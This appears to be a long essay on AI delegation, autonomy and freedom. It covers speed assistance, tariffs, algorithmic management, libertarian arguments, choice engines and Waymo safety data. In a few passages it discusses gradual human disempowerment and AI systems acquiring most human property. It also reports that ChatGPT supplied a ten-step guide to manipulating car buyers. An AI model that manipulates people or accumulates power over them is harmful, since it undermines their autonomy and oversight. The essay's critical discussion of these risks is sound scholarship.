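New European cars already come close to detecting all speeding. The Commission's rules specify how long a driver can exceed the limit before certain audible or pedal warnings begin. At a steady speed, the driver has six seconds when just above the limit, five at 10 per cent over and three at 30 per cent over. Manufacturers may also allow a tolerance of up to 3 per cent in the limit that triggers the alerts. A police officer can make such allowances without ever stating them, but for software somebody has to decide exactly how much leeway people should have.

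This falls short of complete enforcement mostly because of legal limits. The speed-assistance system may not continuously record speeding, and it may keep or send data about particular incidents only as needed to function or to comply with other vehicle-approval rules. Manufacturers must report how often drivers switch the system off or override the limit, but only as ratios. New vehicles also carry a crash recorder that nobody may deactivate. It stores the vehicle's speed shortly before, during and immediately after a collision, but it may not store anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner. Authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis.

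A later legislature could relax these limits, and much of the equipment would already be in people's cars. That would be an example of what Frischmann and Selinger call creep. But the present rules are evidence against such creep, because the legislators foresaw the use of these systems for surveillance and restricted it.

There is also a case for complete enforcement. Lucy's basic requirements for the rule of law include enforcement that matches the written rules. A speed limit that nearly everyone breaks does badly by that standard, especially if the police decide whom to stop and treat some groups more leniently. A driver who loses her leeway can do less than before, but she never had a right to speed. If the leeway was valuable because the limit was too low, raising the limit for everyone would be fairer.

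### Lawful but dearer

Xcel could have managed demand on hot afternoons through prices alone. O'Connor describes two kinds of pricing that Colorado's utilities use. Time-of-use rates make electricity more expensive when demand is high. Demand charges bill customers for the most power they draw at any one time, so running several large appliances together costs more.

A hypothetical utility bills each household a monthly demand charge of $2 for each kilowatt of its highest use. An oven and a dryer draw 3 kilowatts each, and a car charger draws 7. A household that runs them one after another peaks at 7 kilowatts and pays $14. One that runs all three together peaks at 13 kilowatts and pays $26, even if it does so only once that month. Both households are free to run their appliances whenever they like. But a household with flexible hours can easily avoid the extra $12, while a parent who has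 to cook, dry clothes and charge the car between six and eight in the evening may not be able to.

The price reflects a real cost, because utilities keep expensive power plants idle for most of the year to meet the highest peaks, and spreading out demand reduces the need for them. The thermostat lock treated someone with a heart condition the same as someone who merely liked a cold bedroom, but a higher price lets the people who most need cooling keep it if they can afford it.

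The utility chooses the tariff, but nobody chooses its effect on a particular parent, who stops drying clothes at seven because of the tariff, her working hours and her income. Whether she can avoid the tariff depends on what other rates are available. Xcel reported that 15 customers switched from its peak-pricing scheme for electric vehicles to a new electricity rate that became available in August 2022.

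A score can be harsher than a tariff because it applies to the person and may shut them out of a service altogether. If the lender's model rates the shop worker too low, she gets no loan at any price. A score is also harder to plan around. The household can work out the $12 in advance, but an applicant who does not know which of her habits count against her may give up harmless ones or change nothing.

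In Scientific American's *Algorithm and Blues*, Frischmann argues that most people will never get to choose whether to live among "smart" systems, because there won't be "a 'plug' or a vote". Frischmann attributes this to powerful investors pursuing a vision of a world run by such systems, and argues that what consumers appear to have chosen is largely the result of habits and dependence that built up around free services. Someone who rejects that account of investors' motives may still accept that people won't get a vote, just as Kahn's rail travellers never got one.

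### Choosing without foresight

Donoghue (2025), in *Freedom under algorithms*, argues that being unable to foresee the consequences of one's choices is itself a loss of freedom. The argument rests on a feminist theory of freedom as the "choosing subject", which holds that people express who they are through choices that serve their own aims. Donoghue imagines a diner who wants to improve her health and always orders the healthiest dish. The dish she gets never has anything to do with her order, and she has to eat it. She has as many options as ever, but choosing among them no longer helps her improve her health.

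Donoghue thinks algorithmic management puts workers in a similar position for two reasons. First, software that learns from data can reach decisions in ways that even its developers often cannot trace, and it tends to become less predictable as it gets better at handling new situations. Second, a worker who talks to her manager every day learns to predict roughly what will annoy him, but she cannot get to know software in that way.

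Donoghue interviewed British couriers and their union representatives, who often said that platforms had "deactivated" people (closed their accounts) for no reason. Donoghue calls this "managerial randomness". The term describes how decisions appear to workers and does not imply that the software decides at random. Fear of deactivation can also keep workers from refusing jobs they are allowed to refuse. Uber's policy states that drivers will face no penalty for cancelling a trip because they feel unsafe, but Donoghue cites research in which drivers accepted passengers they thought dangerous because they feared losing their accounts.

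Donoghue cites a 2023 survey of 810 Uber and Lyft drivers, in which two-thirds had experienced temporary or permanent deactivation. The survey also found that 18 per cent had lost their car and 12 per cent their home after deactivation. The organisations behind it, the Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United, campaign on drivers' behalf, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The survey also has no comparison group of workers under human managers, who can be capricious too. Donoghue accepts that every worker runs some risk of dismissal and attributes the special insecurity of platform work to algorithmic management combined with independent-contractor status. Some of the workers' difficulty in predicting what will happen to them may therefore be due to employment law.

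The technical half of the argument is weaker than it looks, because people can predict a system's results without being able to predict each step. Donoghue's main illustration is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which baffled expert observers with a move in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, played even more strangely and beat the original by 100 games to nil. Even though its moves were hard to predict, it was soon easy to predict that it would win. Similarly, a driver doesn't need to understand how the software makes decisions if she can predict her pay. A British drivers' union wants Uber to replace its "dynamic" fares, which change with supply and demand, with a fixed rate of £2.50 a mile plus 50p a minute. A ten-mile trip lasting half an hour would then always pay £40, however complicated the system that assigned it.

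Explanations would help drivers less than a fixed rate. Donoghue's example is a message telling a driver that three more trips during Friday's peak would have earned her a £75 bonus. The message helps her only if the same rule applies next Friday, and Uber updates its pricing model often.

Drivers' uncertainty about pay results from Uber's decisions to vary its fares and change the model so frequently. Their fear of refusing a dangerous passenger is a better example of a constraint that nobody chose. Uber's written policy lets drivers refuse, and they would rather do so, but they continue the trip because they cannot tell how the software will treat a cancellation.

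## The libertarian objection

A libertarian can accept that staffed counters close and fallbacks become more expensive, and that no household wanted this, yet still deny that anyone has become less free. The objection combines four claims. First, adopting a useful system is itself an exercise of freedom. Second, competition will supply an alternative where people want one. Third, no official knows which freedoms people value. Fourth, the state endangers freedom more than any scheduling program does because it can fine and imprison people, so rules meant to protect autonomy could take away more freedom than they preserve. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and several writers who defend them are liberals or conservatives rather than libertarians.

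### Twenty-five cents a ticket

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument that free choices cannot add up to an injustice in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to start with whatever distribution of wealth they think is just. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. Over a season, a million people gladly pay, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. The distribution is no longer the one the reader called just, but everyone who paid chose to, and everyone else still has what they had before.

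In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick concludes that whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just. A state that wanted to restore the original distribution would have to keep interfering with what people do with their own money. The book predates the data economy, but *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026), which takes the opposite side, explains that on Nozick's view even a well-meant redistribution of the value firms derive from data would be an unjust taking.

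The argument also applies to delegation if we replace money with decisions. Suppose everyone in a town books appointments at a staffed counter, and nobody has any complaint about their freedom. One household after another hands its bookings to an AI service, as each has a right to do. Eventually one company's software handles nearly all the bookings and the counter closes. If nobody used force or fraud, Nozick's reasoning implies that nobody has suffered an injustice. A law that made the households keep paying for the counter would be the first interference with anyone's freedom.

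Ten of the hundred households in the earlier example hated the AI service and switched only because the others' departure had made staying too expensive. Nozick argued that other people's actions limit everyone's options, and that this makes a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry. The women all agree on how to rank the men, and the men all agree on how to rank the women. The top-ranked man and woman choose each other, then the next two, and so on, until the last two can marry only each other or nobody. Nozick says they still marry voluntarily, because the others had a right to marry as they did.

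This reply defends the use of "voluntary" by making its meaning depend on a theory of rights. Whether a choice is voluntary no longer depends on how many options a person has, though autonomy partly does. The ten households may have no right to a staffed counter, but they have still lost the use of one. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related objection in 1977, arguing that what people can do with their holdings depends on what others hold, so Chamberlain's fortune affects even the people who stayed at home. And a fan who pays a quarter to watch basketball has not agreed to live alongside someone with that much power, just as Kahn's rail travellers never agreed to the closure of their line.

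Competition can put people who refuse AI systems at a disadvantage and eventually leave them unable to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition can constrain the overall outcome even if everyone is free, locally and for a time, to make uncompetitive choices. They also quote MacInnes and colleagues' harsher summary that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with libertarians that people would hand over power voluntarily, but expects that humanity would probably not survive for long afterward. Nozick's principle does not contradict this, because an outcome can be just by that principle and still be bad.

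Nozick also set a limit on property rights. The owner of a desert's only waterhole may not charge whatever he likes, even if the other waterholes dried up through no fault of his. An AI company looks more like the researcher in another of Nozick's examples, who invents a drug and may set its price because nobody would have the drug otherwise. But a company that became the only way to access a bank account would be a harder case, particularly if its success had eliminated the other ways.

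### A price between 3 and 5

In the household example, the staffed service closes even though it costs only 300 a year and is worth 5 to each of the hundred households as a backup. A believer in markets would point out that a firm could profit by taking over the service and selling the right to use it for between 3 and 5 a year, much as motoring clubs sell breakdown cover. Below 3, the firm would lose money even if every household joined, and above 5, none would join.

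At a price of 4, the firm would make a profit of 100. Each household would be 6 better off than before the AI service arrived, compared with 5 if the counter had closed. The threat of a rival would push the price down towards 3. The firm wouldn't need every household to subscribe, because 75 subscribers would cover its costs at a price of 4, and 60 would at 5.

This works if the firm can exclude households that haven't paid. When the AI service breaks down, only subscribers get appointments, so each household has a reason to subscribe.

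Now suppose the firm can't exclude anyone. The fallback might be a network of shops that still take cash, which is useful to every resident, including those who don't pay for it. If the network survives, a household that paid 4 gains 1, while one that paid nothing gains 5. A household's payment decides whether the network survives only if exactly 74 others have paid, so most households will wait for their neighbours to pay, and the network will disappear even though all of them would rather have paid than lost it. A pledge that takes effect only once 75 households have signed would protect them from wasting their money, but each would still prefer to be among the 25 who don't sign.

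Some worthwhile fallbacks would fail even if the firm could exclude households that don't pay. If 20 households value the service at 9 each and the other 80 at 2 each, it is worth 340 in total, which is more than it costs. But the firm would collect 180 at a price of 9 and 200 at a price of 2, and neither covers the cost. It could survive only by charging more to the 20 households that value the service more, which would require knowing which ones they are.

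Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI could remove many of these obstacles. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a private deal without regulation. Bargaining among thousands of people has never been easy, but Krier imagines everyone having a personal AI agent that negotiates for them. The agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name the price at which they would accept a factory's emissions.

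Krier accepts that other people's choices can shrink a person's options. If every bar could set its own smoking policy and most allowed smoking, non-smokers would have far fewer places to socialize. Krier counts that as a real loss, but wants people to negotiate a price for it instead of banning smoking. The same agents could in principle collect subscriptions for a staffed counter. Easier negotiation doesn't stop people from exaggerating or holding out, though. Krier proposes that those who persistently name absurd prices should lose voting weight or pay a fee based on what they claim, and somebody would need the power to enforce that. Krier also notes that bargaining needs a starting point. Who must pay whom depends on whether residents have a right to a counter or its owner has a right to close it, and Krier leaves such questions to courts and democratic politics.

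Krier relies on competition to keep agents loyal, since users can leave a bad one when switching is very easy. But he also hopes that agents will learn their users' values and circumstances over time. An agent with ten years of such knowledge would be hard to leave unless its user could take that knowledge to a competitor.

Some evidence suggests that people will pay for alternatives to automation. An article in Mises Wire, the online magazine of the libertarian Mises Institute, predicts that they will pay more for imperfect, human-made things as machines make perfect ones abundant, and says they already do so for food, furniture, music and clothing. Sellers can withhold all of these goods from anyone who doesn't pay, so the market should supply them well. They are weaker evidence about cash or about road signs for drivers without navigation. The article identifies monopoly, not automation,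 as the real threat, and without competition the price of a fallback could stay near 5, or the AI provider could buy the counter and shut it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, look to democratic government to provide goods that nobody can be kept from using. They use a theory in which leaders spend money to stay in power. A dictator needs few supporters and can buy each of them off, but a leader who needs half the voters will find it cheaper to provide things that everyone can use. That may well keep a cash network running, but it relies on tax funding, which many libertarians hoped to avoid.

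### What no planner knows

An official who wanted to save valuable fallbacks would have to find out which ones are valuable. The official can't tell from the hundred households' behaviour, since they all switch however much the fallback is worth to them. If the official orders them all to keep funding the counter and it is worth only 2, each household is 1 a year worse off than if the counter had closed.

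The economist Hayek (1945) gave the classic statement of this difficulty in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that much of what matters for economic decisions is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among millions of people and which no one can collect in full. Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society* quotes his conclusion that planning based on statistics cannot take direct account of such circumstances, so the planner must find some way to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without having to share it. A shopkeeper who sees the price of coffee rise can order less without knowing that a frost in Brazil caused the increase.

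The argument is strong against an official who decides from a distance which counters to keep, but weaker as a defence of market outcomes, because a market can reflect the value of a fallback only if someone offers it for sale. Ithaca's railway ticket sales, for example, did not reflect the local knowledge that Hayek valued. Nor does every protective rule require central knowledge. Under the European right to have a loan decision reviewed, each applicant judges whether her case is worth the trouble.

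Hayek argued against government planning on the grounds that central planners lack local knowledge, and the same difficulty arises when the planner is a private firm's software. A program that sets rotas for 500 shops from head office, for example, lacks information that the workers have, such as why two parents who share childcare can't work the same evening. Anyone who opposes state planning on Hayek's grounds therefore has a reason to be suspicious of central AI management, including by private firms, although a libertarian would add that workers can leave a firm more easily than a country.

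AI may also weaken Hayek's argument. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) models a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in a chain. Having headquarters direct both cafés together multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. Without headquarters, she could realise a share α of the effort's uncoordinated value. Central ownership is sure to produce more if λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is a fifth, for example, this condition is met when coordination multiplies the value of her effort by more than 1.6.

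This holds only if headquarters can obtain what the managers know. When a manager can't convey her sense of local tastes, the model supports Hayek, and the business does better if she owns the ovens. Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. In a version with 21 managers and the same α of 0.2, central ownership is sure to do better if λ is above 1.22 when headquarters can handle all 21 cafés, but λ must be above 3.66 when it can handle only seven.

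Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to help headquarters by turning know-how into data and by raising the amount of data that one decision-maker can use. They trace the trend back to the 1980s, when the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level," its co-founder said. Their model measures output, so it doesn't show whether the shop managers minded. According to an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defenders of markets have had two justifications, freedom and the efficient use of information, which long seemed to reinforce each other. If central AI becomes the more efficient planner, those who care about freedom may have to defend local decisions that cost money.

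Goldstein and Salib think this overestimates AI. They distinguish aggregating information, which computers plainly help with, from eliciting it. People often can't explain what they want, but they reveal it when they choose among real products at real prices. In a stronger version of the argument, also from Hayek, the information doesn't exist until they choose. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves concede that machines may always have trouble learning people's preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones.

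If the stronger version is right, delegation poses a problem even when the state is not involved. A person whose assistant chooses her groceries, holidays and evening classes makes fewer of the choices that would have helped her discover what she wanted. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment*, an essay in the tradition of Adam Smith, makes the point by comparing AI agents with prices. Prices coordinate people's means and leave them to choose their own ends, whereas an agent can suggest the ends as well.

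### Regulators and their clients

The state can take people's money or imprison them, whereas a company can refuse to deal with them, so libertarians ask who would enforce a rule protecting autonomy and what else the enforcer could do with that power. ScheerPost's *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* (2026) uses George Stigler's theory that industries tend to capture their regulators to predict that an AI licensing authority would serve the industry, with incumbents writing the thresholds. The article proposes giving people property rights instead, so that firms would have to buy data at a price the owner accepts and answer directly to those their models harm. Collecting societies, which already license many small uses of copyrighted work, could handle the paperwork. In the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, the host similarly asks whether politicians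 can ever steer a new technology without suppressing innovation or protecting the largest companies.

Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that regulation "invites path dependency" because rules that legislators write before they understand a technology can lock society into a bad arrangement. He also expected interest groups to use an AI regulator to protect jobs rather than prevent catastrophes, and pointed to laws that restrict AI mental-health services. His objection applies the lock-in argument to law. Like an AI service, a rule that keeps a staffed counter open creates people who depend on it and will defend it, and the rule may remain in force after the reason for it is gone.

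The state can also be the most dangerous user of AI. Ball told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that a private company, Anthropic, restricted the use of its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons in a contract it signed with the US Department of Defense in June 2024, and that the two parties later disputed these restrictions.

These are good reasons to be careful about new agencies, but they don't apply equally to every rule. The EU's law on speed assistance, for example, restricts manufacturers but also limits how far anyone can use the equipment for surveillance. Property rights are not an alternative to state power either, because courts and police enforce them. *Classical Liberalism and the Problem of Technological Change* (2018), which is sympathetic to markets, acknowledges that property is distinct from liberty and constrains it. One person's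 right to a field restricts everyone else who would like to walk across it. A new right to one's data would also be a law that restricts others, and someone would have to set its limits.

### Domestication, dispersal and a "silent consensus"

People who distrust regulation disagree about whether AI threatens everyday freedom. The Mercatus Center essay *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About* predicts "human domestication", similar to the way wolves became loyal companions, and considers this far more likely than extinction. In the world it describes, most law-abiding people enjoy robotaxis, personal tutors and fares based on what each person is willing to pay. A growing minority, including felons, dissidents, aggressive protesters and their families, are put on no-fly, no-ride and no-bank lists. Eventually too many people depend on AI for anyone to remove it, as with the motorways that cut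 through American neighbourhoods.

The essay nevertheless opposes a pause in AI development. It argues that armies and intelligence agencies would ignore a pause, so only the useful commercial services would stop. It cites drones as a precedent. The American military has flown large ones for twenty years, while Walmart needed two licensed operators for each delivery and could fly only a mile in Florida. This is a serious argument against a pause, but it doesn't apply to milder measures. The essay ends by asking who can be cut off from essential services and who decides. A law guaranteeing everyone a bank account would answer part of that without delaying AI development.

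A second Mises Wire article, *We're Freaking Doomed without Freedom from State Rule*, sees the danger in AI fusing with the state, which could make it the most efficient instrument of tyranny yet. The article argues that AI could be among history's greatest liberating tools if it remains dispersed among competing users, firms and communities. As evidence, it cites the genocide, famine and war of the twentieth century, for which states, not anarchists, were responsible. That record is a strong reason to fear governments with powerful AI, but it doesn't show that AI will stay dispersed if governments leave it alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model predicts larger firms and more concentrated industries. Dispersal may not bring freedom either, since the Mercatus essay gives decentralisation as one reason nobody will be able to get rid of AI.

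Ball has moved between hope and alarm. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board Ball has served, quotes an essay in which Ball objects to asking where "we" are going with AI, because no single mind governs the world and "History does not unfold by show of hands." This is close to the premise that nobody chooses the result, though Ball treats it as normal in history. In the interview with Wiblin, Ball worried that an AI company worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem", and that many people might end up in a "gift economy" of care work, religion and sex work.

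By October 2026, Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball used a Harvard lecture to attack the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will surpass people and take over the running of companies and governments. Ball said that people in the industry share this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. As evidence against the belief, Ball said that displacement has been slow. Someone who held it five or ten years ago and heard what today's systems can do would probably have predicted much more joblessness and disempowerment than has occurred.

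This is a fair point against confident forecasts, and the argument about gradual loss should take it into account. But Ball's comparison relies on what he thinks others would have predicted, not on predictions they wrote down. Employment is also a poor measure of everyday options, since a town can have full employment and no counters staffed by people. Ball conceded that if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window." Nozick's and Hayek's arguments would be among the first to need revision, because both assume that people own, trade and decide.

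### Would markets and votes keep people in charge?

Goldstein and Salib reply to Kulveit and colleagues' thesis of gradual disempowerment. They first argue that if AI replaced most human work, voters would demand redistribution because they do not want to starve. Redistribution would give ordinary people money to spend, so companies would keep making what those people want, even if machines did nearly all the production.

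Libertarian critics also dispute the comparison with states that live on oil. The comparison draws on the economist Hazem Beblawi's theory that a government can neglect its citizens when its income comes from abroad and only a few people are needed to collect it. They argue that a government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on its citizens, because the owners could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike. And if one company owned all the AI, the majority could vote to regulate the company heavily or take it over.

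This is a better answer than saying that every step was voluntary, because it identifies what would push back. But the power to shut down production would belong to the AI's owners, and the shop worker with the automated rota might not be one of them. Goldstein and Salib reply that taxes and transfers would spread ownership. That depends on elections continuing to decide who governs, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to voters partly because they need voters' labour. Neither side can settle this from history, since no democracy has yet had to manage without its citizens' labour.

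A strict libertarian also cannot give this reply, because it depends on large, permanent transfers from the owners of AI to everyone else, and Nozick argued that such transfers are unjust. A libertarian might prefer the proposal in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Assadi would give AI systems property rights so that they come to rely on the property system. They would then have a reason not to rob or kill people, because doing so would undermine a system extremely valuable to them.

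People might lose much of their influence even if their property is secure. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) describes a future in which humans contribute little and live off their capital, and calls it perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view. But Beren doesn't expect this by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people initially own all the capital and the rule of law survives. AI systems that are far better at investing and negotiating could use ordinary contracts to acquire most of what people own. That outcome would be just under Nozick's principle if each transfer was voluntary and honest.

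## The case for letting AI decide where it decides better

Libertarians defend a person's right to delegate to AI whether or not the AI decides well. Other writers want a system to play a larger part in a decision if it does better than people, for example by picking better pensions or driving more safely. The weaker version of this view lets the system steer people as long as they can decline. The stronger version holds that declining becomes wrong once the system has been shown to be safer.

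### Choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge* with Richard Thaler, is the best-known defender of steering people's choices while letting them opt out. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) begins with evidence that measures aimed at everybody often miss the people who need them. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on people who struggle with it. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports about their energy use. Such a measure can improve choices on average and still do more harm than good.

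Sunstein therefore wants to tailor the help. A "choice engine" is a tool, usually online, that uses information about a person and her preferences to recommend a choice. A laptop buyer might enter a limit of $1,200 and a battery life of eight hours and get a short list. An engine with AI could also correct for "present bias", the tendency to give the future too little weight. Sunstein cites a study of American car buyers who gave a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted to its present value, only as much weight as 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price.

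Suppose one of two otherwise identical cars costs $800 more but saves $2,500 in fuel at present value. A buyer who counts those savings at 25 cents on the dollar values them at $625, so she picks the cheaper car and ends up $1,700 worse off. A recommendation system that ranked cars by price plus fuel costs would put the more efficient car first, and she could still ignore the ranking.

Defaults steer people more strongly than recommendations do. Many American employers automatically enrol their staff in a retirement plan, often a diversified index fund, and let them leave or switch. Sunstein suggests enrolling each employee in the plan most likely to benefit her, given what the employer knows about her.

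To see what personalising adds, suppose a share fund suits 60 of a firm's 100 employees, a bond fund suits the other 40, and four in five people stay in whatever plan they start with. If the firm enrols everyone in the share fund, eight of the 40 will switch and 32 will stay in the wrong plan. If an AI system picks the right fund for 95 of the employees, one of the other five will switch and four will stay in the wrong plan.

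Sunstein holds that this preserves freedom because every option remains available and people can easily reject the default. The opt-out also allows for people wanting different things, and it protects them when the engine is wrong about them. In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) connects this to Mill and Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly by arguing that people know things about their own lives that outsiders don't.

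An engine can make opting out difficult or impossible, however. Sunstein describes a moderately paternalistic engine that displays "are you sure you want to?" and requires several clicks, and a highly paternalistic one that allows only the plan it chooses. He doesn't rule out the second kind in principle. He calls freedom of choice "only a presumption", which evidence of large harm to people's future selves might overcome.

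Inertia keeps people in bad defaults as well as good ones. If the firm's pension provider chose a default plan with high fees that suited nobody, 80 of the 100 employees would still stay in it, even though they could opt out as easily as before. Sunstein recognizes this danger and wants legal safeguards against deception, hidden fees and plainly inferior options. To test how easily AI could exploit buyers, he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. It gave him ten steps, starting with showing buyers even more expensive cars so that the target price would look reasonable.

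### Whether an opt-out is enough

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects to choice engines even when they are honest and accurate. It argues that Sunstein uses only half of Mill's case for freedom. Mill thought people usually know their own circumstances best, and AI may weaken that argument by knowing more. But he also thought people develop judgement by choosing, and that anyone who merely follows custom "gains no practice either in discerning or in desiring what is best". A woman who accepts an engine's choice of car may get a better car without having worked out what she wanted from one. This hardly matters if it happens once, but the essay imagines her doing it for every significant decision over ten years. She could still opt out, but she would have little independent judgement to rely on.

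The essay distinguishes agency (getting what one wants) from autonomy, which includes setting the standards for judging the options. An engine could increase the first and reduce the second. The risk comes from Sunstein's aim of helping people choose as they would if they were well informed and unbiased, because somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. The buyer who chose the cheaper car may have expected to lose her job and needed the $800 now. If the engine classes her caution as present bias, it will steer her away from a sensible decision. If she then learns to see her caution as a bias too, she will feel she is becoming more rational. The essay calls this shift of priorities from person to system "constitutional drift".

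Cosmos Institute goes too far when it says that the engine necessarily defines the bias. Sunstein's engines could prompt buyers to say what they care about and show them how the ranking changes when they change their answers. A buyer could tell such an engine about her job. But Sunstein also suggests that AI might decide how much information to show each person by default, based on its estimate of what she would want if she were informed and unbiased. She would then rely on the engine to choose the information she needed to check its judgement.

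Sunstein has two replies to critics of steering people's choices. In an abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Choosing Not to Choose*, he points out that many people would rather leave their health or retirement plan to an institution they trust, and might pay it to choose. Forcing them to decide for themselves overrides what they want, so it can be paternalistic too. In a second abstract on The Living Library, he argues that "choice architecture", the arrangement in which people meet their options, is unavoidable. For example, an employer who enrols nobody in a pension has made non-enrolment the default.

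These replies work well against anyone who would abolish defaults, but less well against the worry about handing over nearly every important choice. Someone who lets an AI system manage her pension so that she can spend her evenings on local politics is still exercising her judgement, probably on something she cares about more. Mill's argument becomes serious when she decides little for herself.

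*From Libertarian Paternalism to AI-Powered Nudging* (2025), a working paper for the research institute IREF, asks whether freedom of choice requires only a formal right to pick among options or also the opportunity to make intentional decisions based on reasons. If it requires both, some parts of a choice engine preserve that freedom better than others. Showing the car buyer that she would save $2,500 gives her a reason to weigh against her need for cash, whereas a pension default that works because she never gets round to changing it gives her none, even if the plan suits her.

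### When outsourcing helps

Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, is more favourable to these tools, though he thinks no single verdict applies to all of them. He judges each by three conditions for autonomy that he adapts from the philosopher Joseph Raz: enough rationality to plan how to reach one's goals, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. More of each makes a person more autonomous, up to a point.

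Danaher thinks digital assistants are unlikely to destroy the capacity to plan, since they are only useful to people who already have goals. They can also help people choose from a large range of options. A viewer facing ten million films in random order might never pick one without a filter, though experiments disagree about how much having too many options hinders people. Losing some independence can even serve a person's aims, as when Danaher used one algorithm to block others that distracted him while he wrote the chapter.

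Danaher also warns against comparing new tools with an imaginary past in which people made up their own minds. The Catholic Church once shaped the choices of many Europeans all day and throughout their lives. He thinks the influences on a typical European today are more varied, even though a few technology companies supply many of them.

Danaher sees the greatest danger in AI's effect on independence. He borrows Karen Yeung's term "hypernudging" for steering that adapts to each person continuously and largely without her noticing. He also fears "micro-domination", a term from Tom O'Shea's work on disability. It means that other people can impose many decisions on someone, each too small to take to court, that together have a large effect on her life. Danaher's example is Janet Vertesi, an expert on big data who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She had to keep it off social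 media and avoid paying by card for anything related to it, and her behaviour was flagged as potentially criminal as a result.

Danaher advises accepting help when a goal matters a great deal and the options are hard to navigate, and thinking twice when the goal is minor and the task easy. By this test, it makes more sense to delegate the choice of a pension than the choice of tonight's film. People who worry mainly about losing the habit of judgement might advise the opposite, because *Brave New Nudge* treats significant choices as the most important ones to practise. The advice differs because Danaher focuses on what a person gains from a particular tool, while the Cosmos essay is about how years of delegating will affect her.

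He ends by raising the more radical possibility that autonomy is valuable only to the extent that it makes people's lives go better. Anyone who believes this has much less reason to insist on an opt-out from a system that makes better decisions.

### The case of the safer driver

Driving is the usual example for the stronger view, because the quality of decisions is easier to measure there than in most areas. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its count, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Regardless of who was at fault, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for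 human drivers.

Waymo made these calculations itself, though from crash reports that federal regulators require. It raised the human figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people are thought not to report. That adjustment is debatable, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer.

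The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found crash rates 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, whereas Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two studies cover different periods and use different benchmarks, so their results needn't match. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. At the US average of a little over one road death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only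 about three over the total distance Waymo has driven.

Three different conclusions could follow from this record, and they need different arguments.

**People may delegate their driving.** This claim needs the least evidence. A passenger who would rather read than drive is entitled to do so if the car endangers others no more than she would. The data easily support that condition on the streets where Waymo operates, and would do so even if the reduction were only 35 per cent.

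**People should delegate their driving.** This claim relies on the moral premise that a driver needs some reason to impose extra danger on pedestrians and cyclists if she can make the same trip with much less. Pedestrian injury crashes were 93 per cent lower in Waymo's data, so the premise is relevant here. The strength of the duty depends on the size of the risk and the burden of avoiding it. At the benchmark rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once in 27 years, and at Waymo's rate about once in 150. That seems a good reason to take the robotaxi when it costs about the same. It is a weaker reason if the robotaxi costs much more, or if she loves driving and takes unusual care. But even a careful driver shouldn't assume that the averages don't apply to her, because she would have to be between five and six times safer than the benchmark to match Waymo's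 rate.

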